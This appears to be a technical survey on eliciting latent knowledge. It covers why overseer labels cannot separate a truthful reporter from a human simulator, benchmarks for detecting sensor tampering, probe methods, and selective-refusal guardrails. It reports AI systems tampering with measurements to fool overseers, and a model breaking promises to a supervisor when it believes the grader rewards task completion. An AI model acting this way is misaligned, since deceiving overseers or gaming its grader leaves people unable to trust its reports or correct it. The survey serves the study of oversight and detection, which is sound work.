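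Here "A is right" means that A's answers are true for the whole pool, and likewise for B. On a checkable scene the two heads give the same answer, so the label is equally probable under both hypotheses and the fraction for that scene is 1. Multiplying 900 of these fractions gives 1, so the labels leave even odds unchanged.

This holds even if the overseer makes mistakes. If they mislabel 2% of the checkable scenes, each fraction is either 0.98/0.98 or 0.02/0.02, so it still equals 1. Nine million more labels of the same kind would change nothing. Giving some scenes more weight, such as those that most resemble the strong AI's plans, wouldn't help either, because both heads are right on all of them.

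Developers who started with a different opinion would also keep it. Someone who thought that training favours simple rules, and that the truthful reporter is simpler, might start with odds of three to one in favour of the head that seems simpler. The 900 labels are not evidence for or against that reasoning.

### Asking about the disputed scenes

The natural next step is to ask the overseer about the ten scenes. The overseer watches each one, sees an undisturbed diamond and answers "Yes" every time, as the human simulator does.

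DivDis's usual 16 labels would cover the ten disputed scenes and six on which the heads agree. The table compares the heads' scores on those 16 labels with their scores on other sets.

| Labels | Truthful reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer, 900 checkable scenes | 900 | 900 |
| Overseer, 10 disputed scenes | 0 | 10 |
| Overseer, 16 most disputed scenes | 6 | 16 |
| Overseer, all 1,000 scenes | 990 | 1,000 |
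| True answers, 10 disputed scenes | 10 | 0 |

If the developers choose whichever head best matches the overseer's labels, a single disputed scene is enough to make them choose the simulator. If they believed the overseer to be right 95% of the time on such scenes, each "Yes" would multiply the odds in favour of B, the wrong head, by 19. Ten "Yes" labels would move the odds from even to about 6 trillion to one in favour of B.

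More careful developers would realise that the overseer would say "Yes" to this footage whether or not the diamond was there. The answer then has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the fraction is again 1 and the odds stay even. The developers avoid a false conclusion, but they still can't tell which hypothesis is right.

The same arithmetic works well for a shortcut ambiguity. For example, B could instead be a head that reports a theft whenever the scene is dark, and the ten disputed scenes could be night scenes in which anyone can see the diamond. One "Yes" from an overseer who is right 95% of the time raises the odds in favour of the truthful reporter from even to 19 to 1, and a second raises them to 361 to 1. The only difference from the case where this calculation went wrong is that the overseer really is right 95% of the time about these night scenes.

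Lee and colleagues' bound on the number of random labels depends on the labeler in the same way. The two reporters' error rates differ by only 1% of the pool, so the bound requires almost 88,000 labels to choose between them with 95% confidence. It therefore makes sense to ask about the disputed scenes directly. But the proof measures each head's error against the labels, whoever provides them. The simulator has no errors when measured against a fooled overseer's labels, so collecting more of those labels makes the developers more likely to choose the simulator.

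Asking several people doesn't help if the footage fools all of them. Repetition is very effective when people's mistakes are independent. If each person is wrong 30% of the time, the majority of 15 people is wrong only about 5% of the time. On the disputed scenes, the majority would be wrong every time, however many people watched. An expert who notices something the others missed could help, but then the scene was one that a better overseer could check.

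### An overseer who says "I cannot tell"

A cautious overseer might decline to answer for all ten disputed scenes, in which case neither head gains a point. Forcing an answer doesn't help, since an overseer who tossed a coin for each scene would favour the truthful reporter about 38% of the time and the simulator equally often, with a tie otherwise.

But a refusal to answer can sometimes be informative. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies labellers who may give a wrong answer or abstain. In the simplest version, the right label is 0 below some unknown threshold on a line and 1 above it, and the labeller abstains more often close to the threshold, where the question is harder. The paper's algorithm can find the threshold from abstentions alone. It keeps an interval that should contain the threshold and repeatedly queries three points inside it.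 If the labeller abstains significantly more often at the middle point than at one of the outer points, the threshold is probably nearer the middle, and the algorithm discards the part of the interval beyond that outer point.

This works only if the abstention rate changes with distance from the threshold. Yan and colleagues give an example in which the labeller abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Abstentions in that range don't help locate the threshold, so the algorithm has to rely on the labels.

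In the vault, the overseer can decide whether to abstain based only on the observations. If the footage of the ten thefts looks just like the footage of the 90 safe scenes, the overseer will abstain equally often on both, and the abstentions will be as uninformative as that flat 68%. A higher abstention rate on the disputed scenes would suggest that the footage contains a clue after all, but the developers would still need some scenes with known answers to learn what the clue meant.

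Falling back on the labels doesn't help either. Even the weakest condition Yan and colleagues consider requires that, for every input, labellers are wrong at most half the time when they answer. An overseer who is wrong about each of the ten thefts violates this condition.

### What active learning assumes about the labeller

The theory of asking for labels where hypotheses disagree assumes a reliable labeller. In *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, Hanneke (2014) uses points on a plane to explain the basic strategy, which goes back to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner in 1994. An unknown straight line separates the points labelled "+" from those labelled "−". After a few labels, many lines are still possible. If they all put a new point on the same side, the algorithm infers its label. If they put it on different sides, the point lies in the region of disagreement, and the algorithm requests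 its label from an expert. Each answer rules out some of the lines and often shrinks the region a lot.

When the expert is always right, this algorithm never discards the true line, and it requests no labels for points whose answers already follow from earlier ones. For the two reporters, the region of disagreement is the ten thefts. The algorithm would request a label for one of them, receive "Yes", and discard the truthful reporter. Only the simulator would then remain, so the algorithm would infer "Yes" for the other nine thefts without requesting more labels. Asking only where the hypotheses disagree makes the algorithm efficient, but here it means asking only about the scenes where this overseer is least reliable.

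Hanneke describes the usual objective as a classifier that typically agrees with the label the expert would give if asked. By that standard the human simulator succeeds completely. The standard is reasonable for Hanneke's example of deciding whether a webpage counts as news, because people's judgement more or less settles that question, but their judgement doesn't settle whether a diamond is in a vault.

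The standard model, as set out in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026), still assumes a single labelling rule, ℓ. A query about an input *x* returns ℓ(*x*), and the learner's error is how often its answers differ from ℓ. When the overseer is fooled, the rule that answers the queries differs from the rule the developers care about on exactly the inputs that the algorithm selects.

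Versions of the theory that allow for noisy labels don't remove the difficulty. According to *Interactive Machine Learning*, an earlier analysis of a noise-tolerant algorithm proves fast learning rates only if the hypotheses include the Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule that gives every input its most probable label. If the labels come from the overseer, the most probable label for each theft is "Yes", so the Bayes-optimal classifier is the human simulator. The ensemble includes the human simulator and therefore meets the condition, but the guarantee is then that the algorithm will learn the wrong head.

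### What unlabelled scenes can add

Perhaps the unlabelled scenes can be used to settle the dispute if the overseer's labels can't. This is a domain adaptation problem, in which a learner has labelled examples from a source and unlabelled examples from a target, and has to do well on the target. Here the checkable scenes are the source and the 100 uncheckable ones are the target.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make this possible:

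- The unlabelled source and target inputs have similar distributions.
- Some rule in the class that the learner considers has a low error on both.
- The right answer for a given input is the same in the source and the target, which researchers call covariate shift.

They proved that covariate shift plus either one of the other assumptions isn't enough to guarantee success, whatever algorithm the learner uses. The simplest construction places source points at odd positions along a line, all labelled 0, and target points at the even positions between them. One possible labelling rule gives every target point a 1, and another gives them all a 0. Both rules agree with all the source labels, so the learner receives identical data in the two cases and must produce the same classifier. That classifier gets each target point wrong under exactly one of the two rules, so its two error rates add up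 to 1 and at least one is a half or more.

The vault satisfies the assumptions of covariate shift, since the truth about the diamond follows the same rule in every scene, and low joint error, since the truthful reporter is right everywhere, but it fails the assumption of similarity. Ben-David and colleagues measure the distance between the source and target distributions by finding the two rules in the class whose rate of disagreement differs most between them, and doubling that difference. The two reporters disagree on none of the checkable scenes and on 10% of the uncheckable ones, which gives a distance of 0.2.

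The developers can calculate how often the two heads disagree on the uncheckable scenes without any labels. If one head is right about everything, the other can be wrong only where they disagree, so choosing the wrong head would give an error rate of at most 10% on those scenes. That rate may be small, but the scenes where the heads disagree include every undetected theft in this vault.

The theorems don't show that domain adaptation is hopeless, because similarity and a low joint error together are enough for learning to succeed. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that unlabelled target data provably helps in some settings, although the learner still needs strong assumptions about how source and target are related, and those assumptions have to come from outside the data.

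The impossibility theorems concern the worst case. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong and Liu (2025) developed an average-case version, in which the learner starts with a probability for each possible truth. They measure how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen all the source and target samples, and prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's average error. If A and B are equally likely, each disputed scene has one bit of uncertainty, and no strategy can expect fewer than five errors on the ten scenes. If the odds are three to one for A, the uncertainty is about 0.81 bits per scene, and choosing A gives an expected 2.5 errors. A justified preference for one kind of reporter can therefore substantially reduce expected errors, but it can't come from the checkable labels.

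### Two vaults with the same evidence

The human simulator matches all the overseer's labels, so no other head can score higher on accuracy. Developers might instead use another selection rule, such as keeping whichever head contradicts the overseer on the disputed scenes. In the example, this rule would select the truthful reporter.

But there could be a second vault in which the diamond is safe in all ten disputed scenes. Head A has learned something irrelevant, such as the length of the AI's plans, and its ten alarms are false. The footage, both heads' answers and all the overseer's labels are the same as in the first vault. Any deterministic rule that uses only this evidence must make the same choice in both vaults, so it will be wrong in one of them. A rule that chooses at random will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

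This makes the limit on resolution strict for any method that chooses between the reporters using only their answers and the overseer's labels, no matter how many labels there are or how the scenes to label are selected. The limit applies to choosing between finished models, much as Theorem 5.2 of Friedl and colleagues applies to training them. The limit on detection is practical and depends on the pool and the ensemble, so developers can loosen it with better scenes and more varied heads. They can also use a dispute they can't resolve, for instance by refusing any plan on which the heads disagree.

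Examining how the heads reach their answers might still tell the two vaults apart, because head A uses the predictor's representation of the diamond in the first vault and the length of the plan in the second. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they identified the right head from the part of an image it relied on, though they already knew which part mattered.

Developers could also use knowledge of the AI's behaviour to decide which hypothesis is right. In the tampering datasets that Daniels and colleagues used, the AI never tampers when the outcome is actually good. When one head outputs "good" and the other "bad", the right answer must therefore be "bad", and nobody has to label a disputed case. The researchers built this fact into ACE by training the heads to disagree in only one direction. The same assumption would lead developers to choose the truthful reporter in the first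 vault but the false alarms in the second, so they would need independent grounds for believing it.

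## Experiments on tampered measurements and on truth beyond human labels

Researchers can't test a method on a scene that nobody can check, because they need the right answer to score it. So they choose questions with known answers, withhold those answers from the method, and replace the overseer with a flawed source of information, such as a set of sensors, a character in a prompt or an automatic grader. How much we can learn about the SmartVault from a result depends on how that source goes wrong, whether the pool includes cases where it does, and what the method uses instead of labels.

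### Sensors that someone can fool

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, researchers at Redwood Research replaced the overseer with several sensors, each giving a yes-or-no reading. Every reading matches the truth in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones, tampering can make all the readings good when the outcome is bad. The researchers call this case a fake positive. In a real positive, the readings and the outcome are all good. Detectors are scored by their AUROC for distinguishing the two. The rule "the outcome is good if every reading is good" corresponds to the human simulator. It fits all the trusted examples but misclassifies every fake positive.

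| Dataset | The hidden truth | The readings | Trusted examples | Fakes among untrusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a Vault | Is the diamond still there after the code has run? | Printed checks of shine, hardness and contents | Programs built from 29 simple templates | 10% |
| Generated Stories | Does the company really have the profit it wanted? | What an auditor would find in three inquiries | Simple stories from a narrow set of prompts | About 15% |
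| Text Properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three changes that the condition triggers when an AI rewrites the text | Texts without other instructions that cause similar changes | About 3% |
| Function Correctness | Is the program correct? | Results of 5 to 10 tests | Functions of at most four lines | 5% |

All four pools therefore contain separating cases. In the vault dataset, each example is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that starts with a diamond in it. In one fake positive, the protector rewrites the functions that report the vault's shine and contents, and the robber then removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, so all three checks indicate a diamond.

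The simplest baseline fine-tunes a language model on the trusted examples, in the hope that it learns the truth rather than the rule about readings. Another trains the model to predict the readings on all the examples, and relies on it being less confident about the fakes. Neither is reliable. On Generated Stories, probes trained on the trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fakes above real successes.

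The better methods make assumptions about how tampering works. If the protector had forgotten to rewrite the shine function, the readings would have conflicted, as they do in 15% of the untrusted vault programs. "Probing for evidence of tampering" trains a probe to distinguish examples with conflicting readings from trusted ones. It then applies the probe to examples where all the readings are good, in the hope that successful tampering looks like failed tampering inside the model. A related idea is that the readings normally agree because the diamond is there, but in a fake they agree for some other reason, and this difference might show up in the predictor's computation.

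Daniels and colleagues report that probing for evidence of tampering originally scored 0.95 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.86 on Generated Stories. On Text Properties it beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers, and on Function Correctness no method beat the baselines. These last two datasets contain no clear traces of failed tampering. For example, a program that passes some tests and fails others is usually an ordinary program with a mistake.

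Failed attempts therefore take the place of labels. The overseer can recognise conflicting readings but not a successful fake, so the method assumes that successful fakes have something in common with the failed attempts that cause conflicts. The Alignment Research Center's hard case doesn't allow this assumption, because undetectable plans there may have nothing recognisably in common with detectable ones. Training could also make failed attempts rare, since an AI that is penalised for conflicting readings has a reason to tamper with every sensor or none. The Redwood researchers suggest having people stage partial tampering, or training a separate copy of the AI to produce it. Their own experiments used fixed datasets, so no AI was adapting to avoid the detector.

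They also explain why they didn't just ask a language model whether the diamond was there. Asking would work on some of these datasets, and they got the "true" answers for Generated Stories this way. But in a case beyond human understanding, they expect the model's answer to reflect whether humans think there is a diamond, because its training text contains no answers that required superhuman understanding.

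### ACE and disagreement in one direction

ACE does not need conflicting readings. Daniels and colleagues tested it with two very small language models, CodeGen-350M on Diamond in a Vault and Pythia-1B on Generated Stories. They treated the untrusted examples, about 10% of which were fakes, as an unlabelled pool and set ACE's lower bound on the mix rate to 0.1.

Over eight runs with different random seeds, ACE's AUROC was within 0.01 of the best method's on Diamond in a Vault and well above the baselines' on Generated Stories. Probing for evidence of tampering was still the best method on both, scoring 0.985 and 0.961. Daniels and colleagues suspect that these scores are higher than the original ones because of chance differences in the underlying predictors, and warn against comparing the two sets. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

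These are good results for a method that ignores most of the information in the readings, but they depend on the assumption that the AI never tampers when the outcome is good. Because of this assumption, the researchers kept only half of ACE's disagreement term and took the head that outputs "bad" on the disputed cases as the truthful one.

This assumption takes the place of a label. Without it, someone would have to find out what happened in at least one of the disputed cases. The method only needs the readings never to look bad when the outcome is good. In many of the vault programs, something rigs a sensor while the diamond stays where it is, which does no harm because the readings and the truth still agree. The stories fit this requirement less well, because in some of them an outsider tries to make a success look like a failure. If the outsider succeeds, the benchmark's score wouldn't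 reflect mistakes on those cases, because it compares only examples in which every reading is good.

A human overseer's mistakes could easily violate the assumption. If the AI moved the diamond to a hidden compartment to protect it, an overseer watching the footage might conclude that a thief had taken it. The human simulator would answer "No" and the truthful reporter "Yes", and the rule would select the simulator. Developers would need to know that the overseer's errors are all in the same direction, which is easier to establish for a few sensors than for a person's beliefs.

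Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE might be useful against an AI sophisticated enough never to leave traces of failed tampering. This is plausible, since ACE doesn't look for conflicts between readings. But the pool contained examples of failed tampering, so the experiment doesn't show how well ACE would do without them.

### Probes that look for consistent beliefs

Some researchers have looked for truth inside language models with no labels at all. In 2022 Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses the fact that consistent beliefs obey the laws of probability. CCS gives the model two versions of a question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a probe on the activations to minimise

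[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

Here *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" version and the "No" version. The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalizes giving both versions a probability of 0.5.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss doesn't single out truth. Let *h* be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has zero loss. So does a probe that reports what a person would believe, if that person is confident and consistent.

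The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla-70B, a language model, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. In many runs, the CCS probe instead learned to tell the two words apart perfectly.

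In a more realistic version, a character took the overseer's place. Each prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copied, then gave her opinion of the review. The researchers chose her opinion at random, so about half the prompts were separating cases. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, not whether the review was positive.

In another experiment, the model had to infer what Alice would say. According to the prompt, Alice answered questions about a text's topic correctly, except that she disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer for companies. On texts about companies, almost half of 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, matched Alice's wrong answers. The other two methods usually gave the right answer.

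This doesn't prove that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, when the prompt states Alice's opinion, a probe could get the same result by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice. Their broader argument depends less on the details of this experiment. Representing what many different people and groups believe helps a language model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs may pass any consistency test that the model's own knowledge passes. Burns had suggested that there might be few enough truth-like features to list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expected many, and a disagreement method faces the same problem when it has a separate simulator for every kind of overseer.

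### "Quirky" models

Probes did better when researchers could train them on trusted answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models answered correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high.

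Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the activations from Alice's prompts. A probe could fit that data perfectly in at least two ways, by learning the right answer or by learning what the model is about to say. These two hypotheses agree on every prompt with Alice but often differ on prompts with Bob, so the problem has the same form as the choice between the two reporters. The researchers gave most of their probes no prompts with Bob, labelled or unlabelled. They hoped instead that simple linear probes, applied to the right layer of the network, would pick up the truth.

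Probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly tracked the truth on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the AUROC gap a probe recovered between a floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained on the true answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap on Bob's prompts. When trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%, an AUROC of about 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

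Including separating cases in the training data didn't help the unsupervised probes. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. The mix of easy and hard questions also changed, so Bob's answers may not be the only reason for the drop. But the result fits the theorem, since Bob's wrong answers can be as consistent as Alice's right ones.

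The supervised results are some of the best evidence that a truthful hypothesis can be easy to find, even when the model gives a different answer. Finding one in the vault would probably be harder. The researchers had fine-tuned every model on true answers to the same type of question, which encouraged it to represent the truth in a usable form. A predictor trained only to forecast camera footage may have no such representation of the diamond.

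Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs across all layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new cases departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many more kinds of detector in a follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They got good results on some tasks but found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

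Other researchers have since moved beyond simple probes. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes methods that train a separate decoder to interpret activations, and proposes instead to train a persona inside the model to report what the model knows. These methods can give much richer answers than a probe, but a decoder or persona trained on answers people can check could still learn to report what people would believe.

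### Harder tests for elicitation without labels

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use only unlabelled hard questions (unsupervised elicitation), methods that use only labelled easy ones (easy-to-hard generalisation), and combinations of the two. They argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. The easy questions were about which of two numbers is larger. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, before any training as assistants.

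They also built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions in the model's activations or the directions along which the activations varied most. One way of combining the probes goes by consensus. It adds each probe with a weight of 1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, and otherwise reverses its answers. The other way weights each probe by

*w* ∝ exp[(*a* − 0.5)/0.1],

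where *a* is the probe's AUROC on the easy questions. With just two probes, scoring 0.9 and 0.7, the better one would get 88% of the weight. This removes probes that are bad at easy questions, but it can't separate two that are equally good at them. If one probe tracked the truth and another tracked what people believe, and both scored 1 on the easy questions, they would get equal weight. Consensus would favour whichever signal more of the probes shared. Canavan and colleagues didn't train any of the probes to disagree, as DivDis or ACE would.

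One of their challenges was a feature more salient to the model than truth. They gave the models pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a statement that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The character stands in for an overseer who is wrong about half the time. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation had much less effect, and a change of tense had almost none, which suggests that the problem is specific to salient features.

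The same thing happened with statements by politicians and other public figures, which the researchers had labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, almost every method still gave answers that matched political leaning better. The exceptions were ensembles of many probes, built from the main directions of variation. Those ensembles had no advantage on comments from a news site. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in these comments, most methods detected toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

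Another challenge was imbalance in the training data, which would also arise in the vault if most plans were safe. The task was to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after training on unlabelled sequences, at least 99% of which were harmless. Only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75 AUROC, reaching 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Imbalance didn't always lower scores. On the maths problems, some unsupervised probes did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, but they did clearly worse when every solution was right.

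The last challenge was to recognise questions without an answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths problems with political opinions, which are neither true nor false. A perfect method would give extreme scores only to the maths problems and middling scores to the opinions, so all the variation in its scores would come from the maths. For every method tested, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation, which means the methods were nearly as confident about the opinions as about the maths. In the vault, a reporter like this would give confident answers about scenes that the predictor didn't understand.

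No method did well on all of these tests, and the researchers conclude that none reliably handles even one of the three challenges. This is stronger evidence against relying on current methods than against the whole approach, because the researchers didn't test disagreement losses, methods that fine-tune the whole model, or more demanding consistency conditions. But the character who agrees with wrong solutions is a fairly mild version of the human simulator, because the character's opinion appears explicitly in the prompt and a person who knows some arithmetic could check every case.

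### Where the right answers entered these experiments

Hiding the right answers from a method during training doesn't remove all their influence. The Redwood researchers used true answers on untrusted data to decide which techniques to feature in their paper. Mallen and colleagues chose each probe's layer by a rule that needs only trusted examples, but they proposed the rule partly because they had found that middle layers generalised better to Bob. Canavan and colleagues used the layer that worked best for CCS on the original maths problems.

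Unsupervised probes sort answers into two groups but don't identify which group is "true", so researchers usually pick the assignment that gives the higher score. This is a minor problem for the vault, because the checkable scenes would show which group is true. Picking the higher score slightly inflates the results of weak probes, since an AUROC of 0.45 becomes 0.55.

Choosing the method is harder to do without true answers. The best technique on Diamond in a Vault was no better than the baselines on Function Correctness, and a developer without true answers wouldn't know which dataset the real problem resembled. ACE has an advantage because Daniels and colleagues tuned it using its loss on held-out unlabelled data. Developers can use that loss to choose between settings, but not to confirm that the resulting head tracks the truth. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method may fail silently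 for this reason. In their experiments each failure showed up in a score, but an overseer who can't check the answers would see only that they were confident.

Even with better scoring, these tests would still be limited to hidden truths that are ordinary human concepts, such as whether a sum is correct or a list contains an object, and that people could have labeled. The results therefore provide substantial evidence about whether methods can find a familiar concept without being told where it differs from a rival, but much less about knowledge that people would struggle to understand.

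### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can avoid needing the right answer by asking questions that don't have one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used such questions in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* to test whether a model aims to do what its users and developers want or to earn high scores from its grader, the automatic process that evaluates it in training. The two aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people intended. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered "4".

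A conflict stated in the prompt is an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognise it as a test and respond accordingly. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and training manuals, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. For the other copy they swapped the preferences. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are how often the two copies use that style, the measure of grader-pleasing is

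*R*₁ − *R*₂,

which is positive when the model's behaviour follows the grader's supposed wishes.

The documents have to mention both parties because, when they described only one in early trials, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that switched to the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, includes a test of its method on models with known aims. The researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. For the grader-pleasing model, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and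 colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training had shifted it towards users.

They then applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader's style grew during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed much less. In a separate test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

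| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the late stage, anyone who tested the model while it believed the grader valued honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. The evidence comes from a single training run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have had side effects. But side effects that were the same at both stages couldn't explain why the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

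In this experiment the grader stands in for the overseer. The researchers created the separation by changing the model and keeping the tasks the same, so there is no pool of separating inputs. They didn't need labels, because they had written the documents and knew what each party was supposed to want.

Developers could try something similar on a reporter. They might train one copy on documents saying the vault's inspectors know about a certain camera fault, and another on documents saying the inspectors have never heard of it, then ask both copies about scenes that involve the fault. The copies' answers should differ if the reporter is a human simulator but not if it is truthful, so developers would not need to know whether the diamond was there.

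This might not work if the reporter has learned a fixed imitation of the overseer that doesn't depend on its other beliefs about people. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they caution that finding no effect on an unfamiliar model could just mean the setup was poor. Changed answers would be good evidence of a human simulator, but unchanged answers would be much weaker evidence of a truthful reporter.

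## What can be done without a trustworthy label

Developers who can't tell which head is right can still use the disagreement. They can be cautious and reject any plan for which a plausible head answers "No" to "Is the diamond still there?" Or they can look for evidence other than the answers, such as how much computation each head does and which parts of the predictor it reads. Better tools for the overseer, or a known direction of tampering, would settle some disagreements. The methods below are for the rest.

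### Refusing unless every hypothesis agrees

A classifier that may decline to answer is called a selective classifier. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the most cautious kind, which never makes a mistake. Let *F* be the set of hypotheses under consideration, and let *V* be those that get all *m* labelled examples right. This classifier answers only when all the hypotheses in *V* agree on the input.

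If the true rule is in *F* and the labels are correct, the true rule is also in *V*, so any answer on which all members of *V* agree is correct. No other method can guarantee zero errors and answer more often, because it would have to answer some input on which members of *V* disagree. Its answer would contradict at least one member, and that member could be the true rule, since every member fits the labels.

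In the pool of 1,000 vault scenes, this rule correctly answers the 990 on which the two reporters agree and refuses to answer on the ten thefts. In the second vault, where head A's alarms are false, it refuses on the same ten scenes, so ten good plans go unused. The rule gives no wrong answers in either vault, and the developers don't need to know which vault they have.

The cost depends on how many hypotheses are in *F*. For a finite *F*, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the rule answers at least

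1 − (|*F*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

of new inputs. With 20 hypotheses, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, that is 98.3%. With 1,000 hypotheses it falls to about 30%. For an infinite *F* there may be no guarantee at all. Even when the hypotheses are just straight lines on a plane, the points can be arranged so that the rule refuses essentially everything, however many labels it has.

These percentages apply only to new inputs of the same kind as the labelled ones, but the guarantee of zero errors holds for any input, because it follows from the true rule being in *V*. On a strong AI's plans, the rule would still make no mistakes, but it might decline to judge nearly all of them.

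### Searching the unlabelled plans for objections

Nobody can list every hypothesis that a neural network could learn, so the Rejectron algorithm in *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) searches for rivals one at a time. It trains an ordinary classifier *h* on the labelled inputs, then looks for a rival that agrees with *h* on those inputs but disagrees with it as often as possible on the unlabelled test inputs. It refuses to classify any test input on which the two differ, and repeats the search until no rival disagrees with *h* on more than a share ε of the remaining test inputs. This is close to what D-BAT does, except that Rejectron refuses the inputs for which D-BAT's users would need a label.

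The proof relies on the true rule being a possible rival, since it agrees with *h* on the labelled inputs. If *h* were wrong on more than ε of the test inputs it answers, the search could have picked the true rule and continued. So when the search stops, *h* answers at most ε of the test inputs wrongly. This holds even if an adversary who knows *h* chose the inputs, which matters for the vault because a search for good-looking plans may find exactly the ones that fool *h*. Ben-David and Urner had shown that without strong assumptions, learning under this kind of shift can be hopeless. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid that result by letting the classifier decline to answer.

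The guarantee is weak for rare thefts. Suppose *h* is the human simulator, which differs from the truth on 1% of the pool. With ε at 2%, the algorithm could stop at once, approve all ten thefts and still meet the guarantee. With a smaller ε, it would catch them but refuse more often. The theorem's default value for ε is also large unless there is a lot of data. For a class of rules with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 10, it is about 17% with 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled inputs, and about 2% with a million of each.

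Goldwasser and colleagues can limit refusals only for inputs that resemble the training data. For other inputs, the limit rises by the statistical distance between their distribution and that of the training data. If the strong AI's plans have no overlap with the checkable scenes, that distance is 1, its maximum, and the guarantee would hold even if every plan were refused.

### Weighing the objections

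If every hypothesis must agree, an absurd one has the same veto as a sensible one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead weight each hypothesis about how the data arise by its probability, starting from a prior and updating it by Bayes' rule. They then rank the hypotheses from most to least probable. A hypothesis stays in the cautious set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The guardrail rejects an action if any hypothesis in the set assigns it too high a probability of harm.

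Suppose the weights are 70% for a human simulator, 25% for a reporter that relies on plan length and 5% for the truthful reporter. With α = 0.1, the truthful reporter would need a weight of at least 10% to be included, so its alarms are ignored. Lowering α to 0.01 keeps it in, and a single alarm from it then stops the plan.

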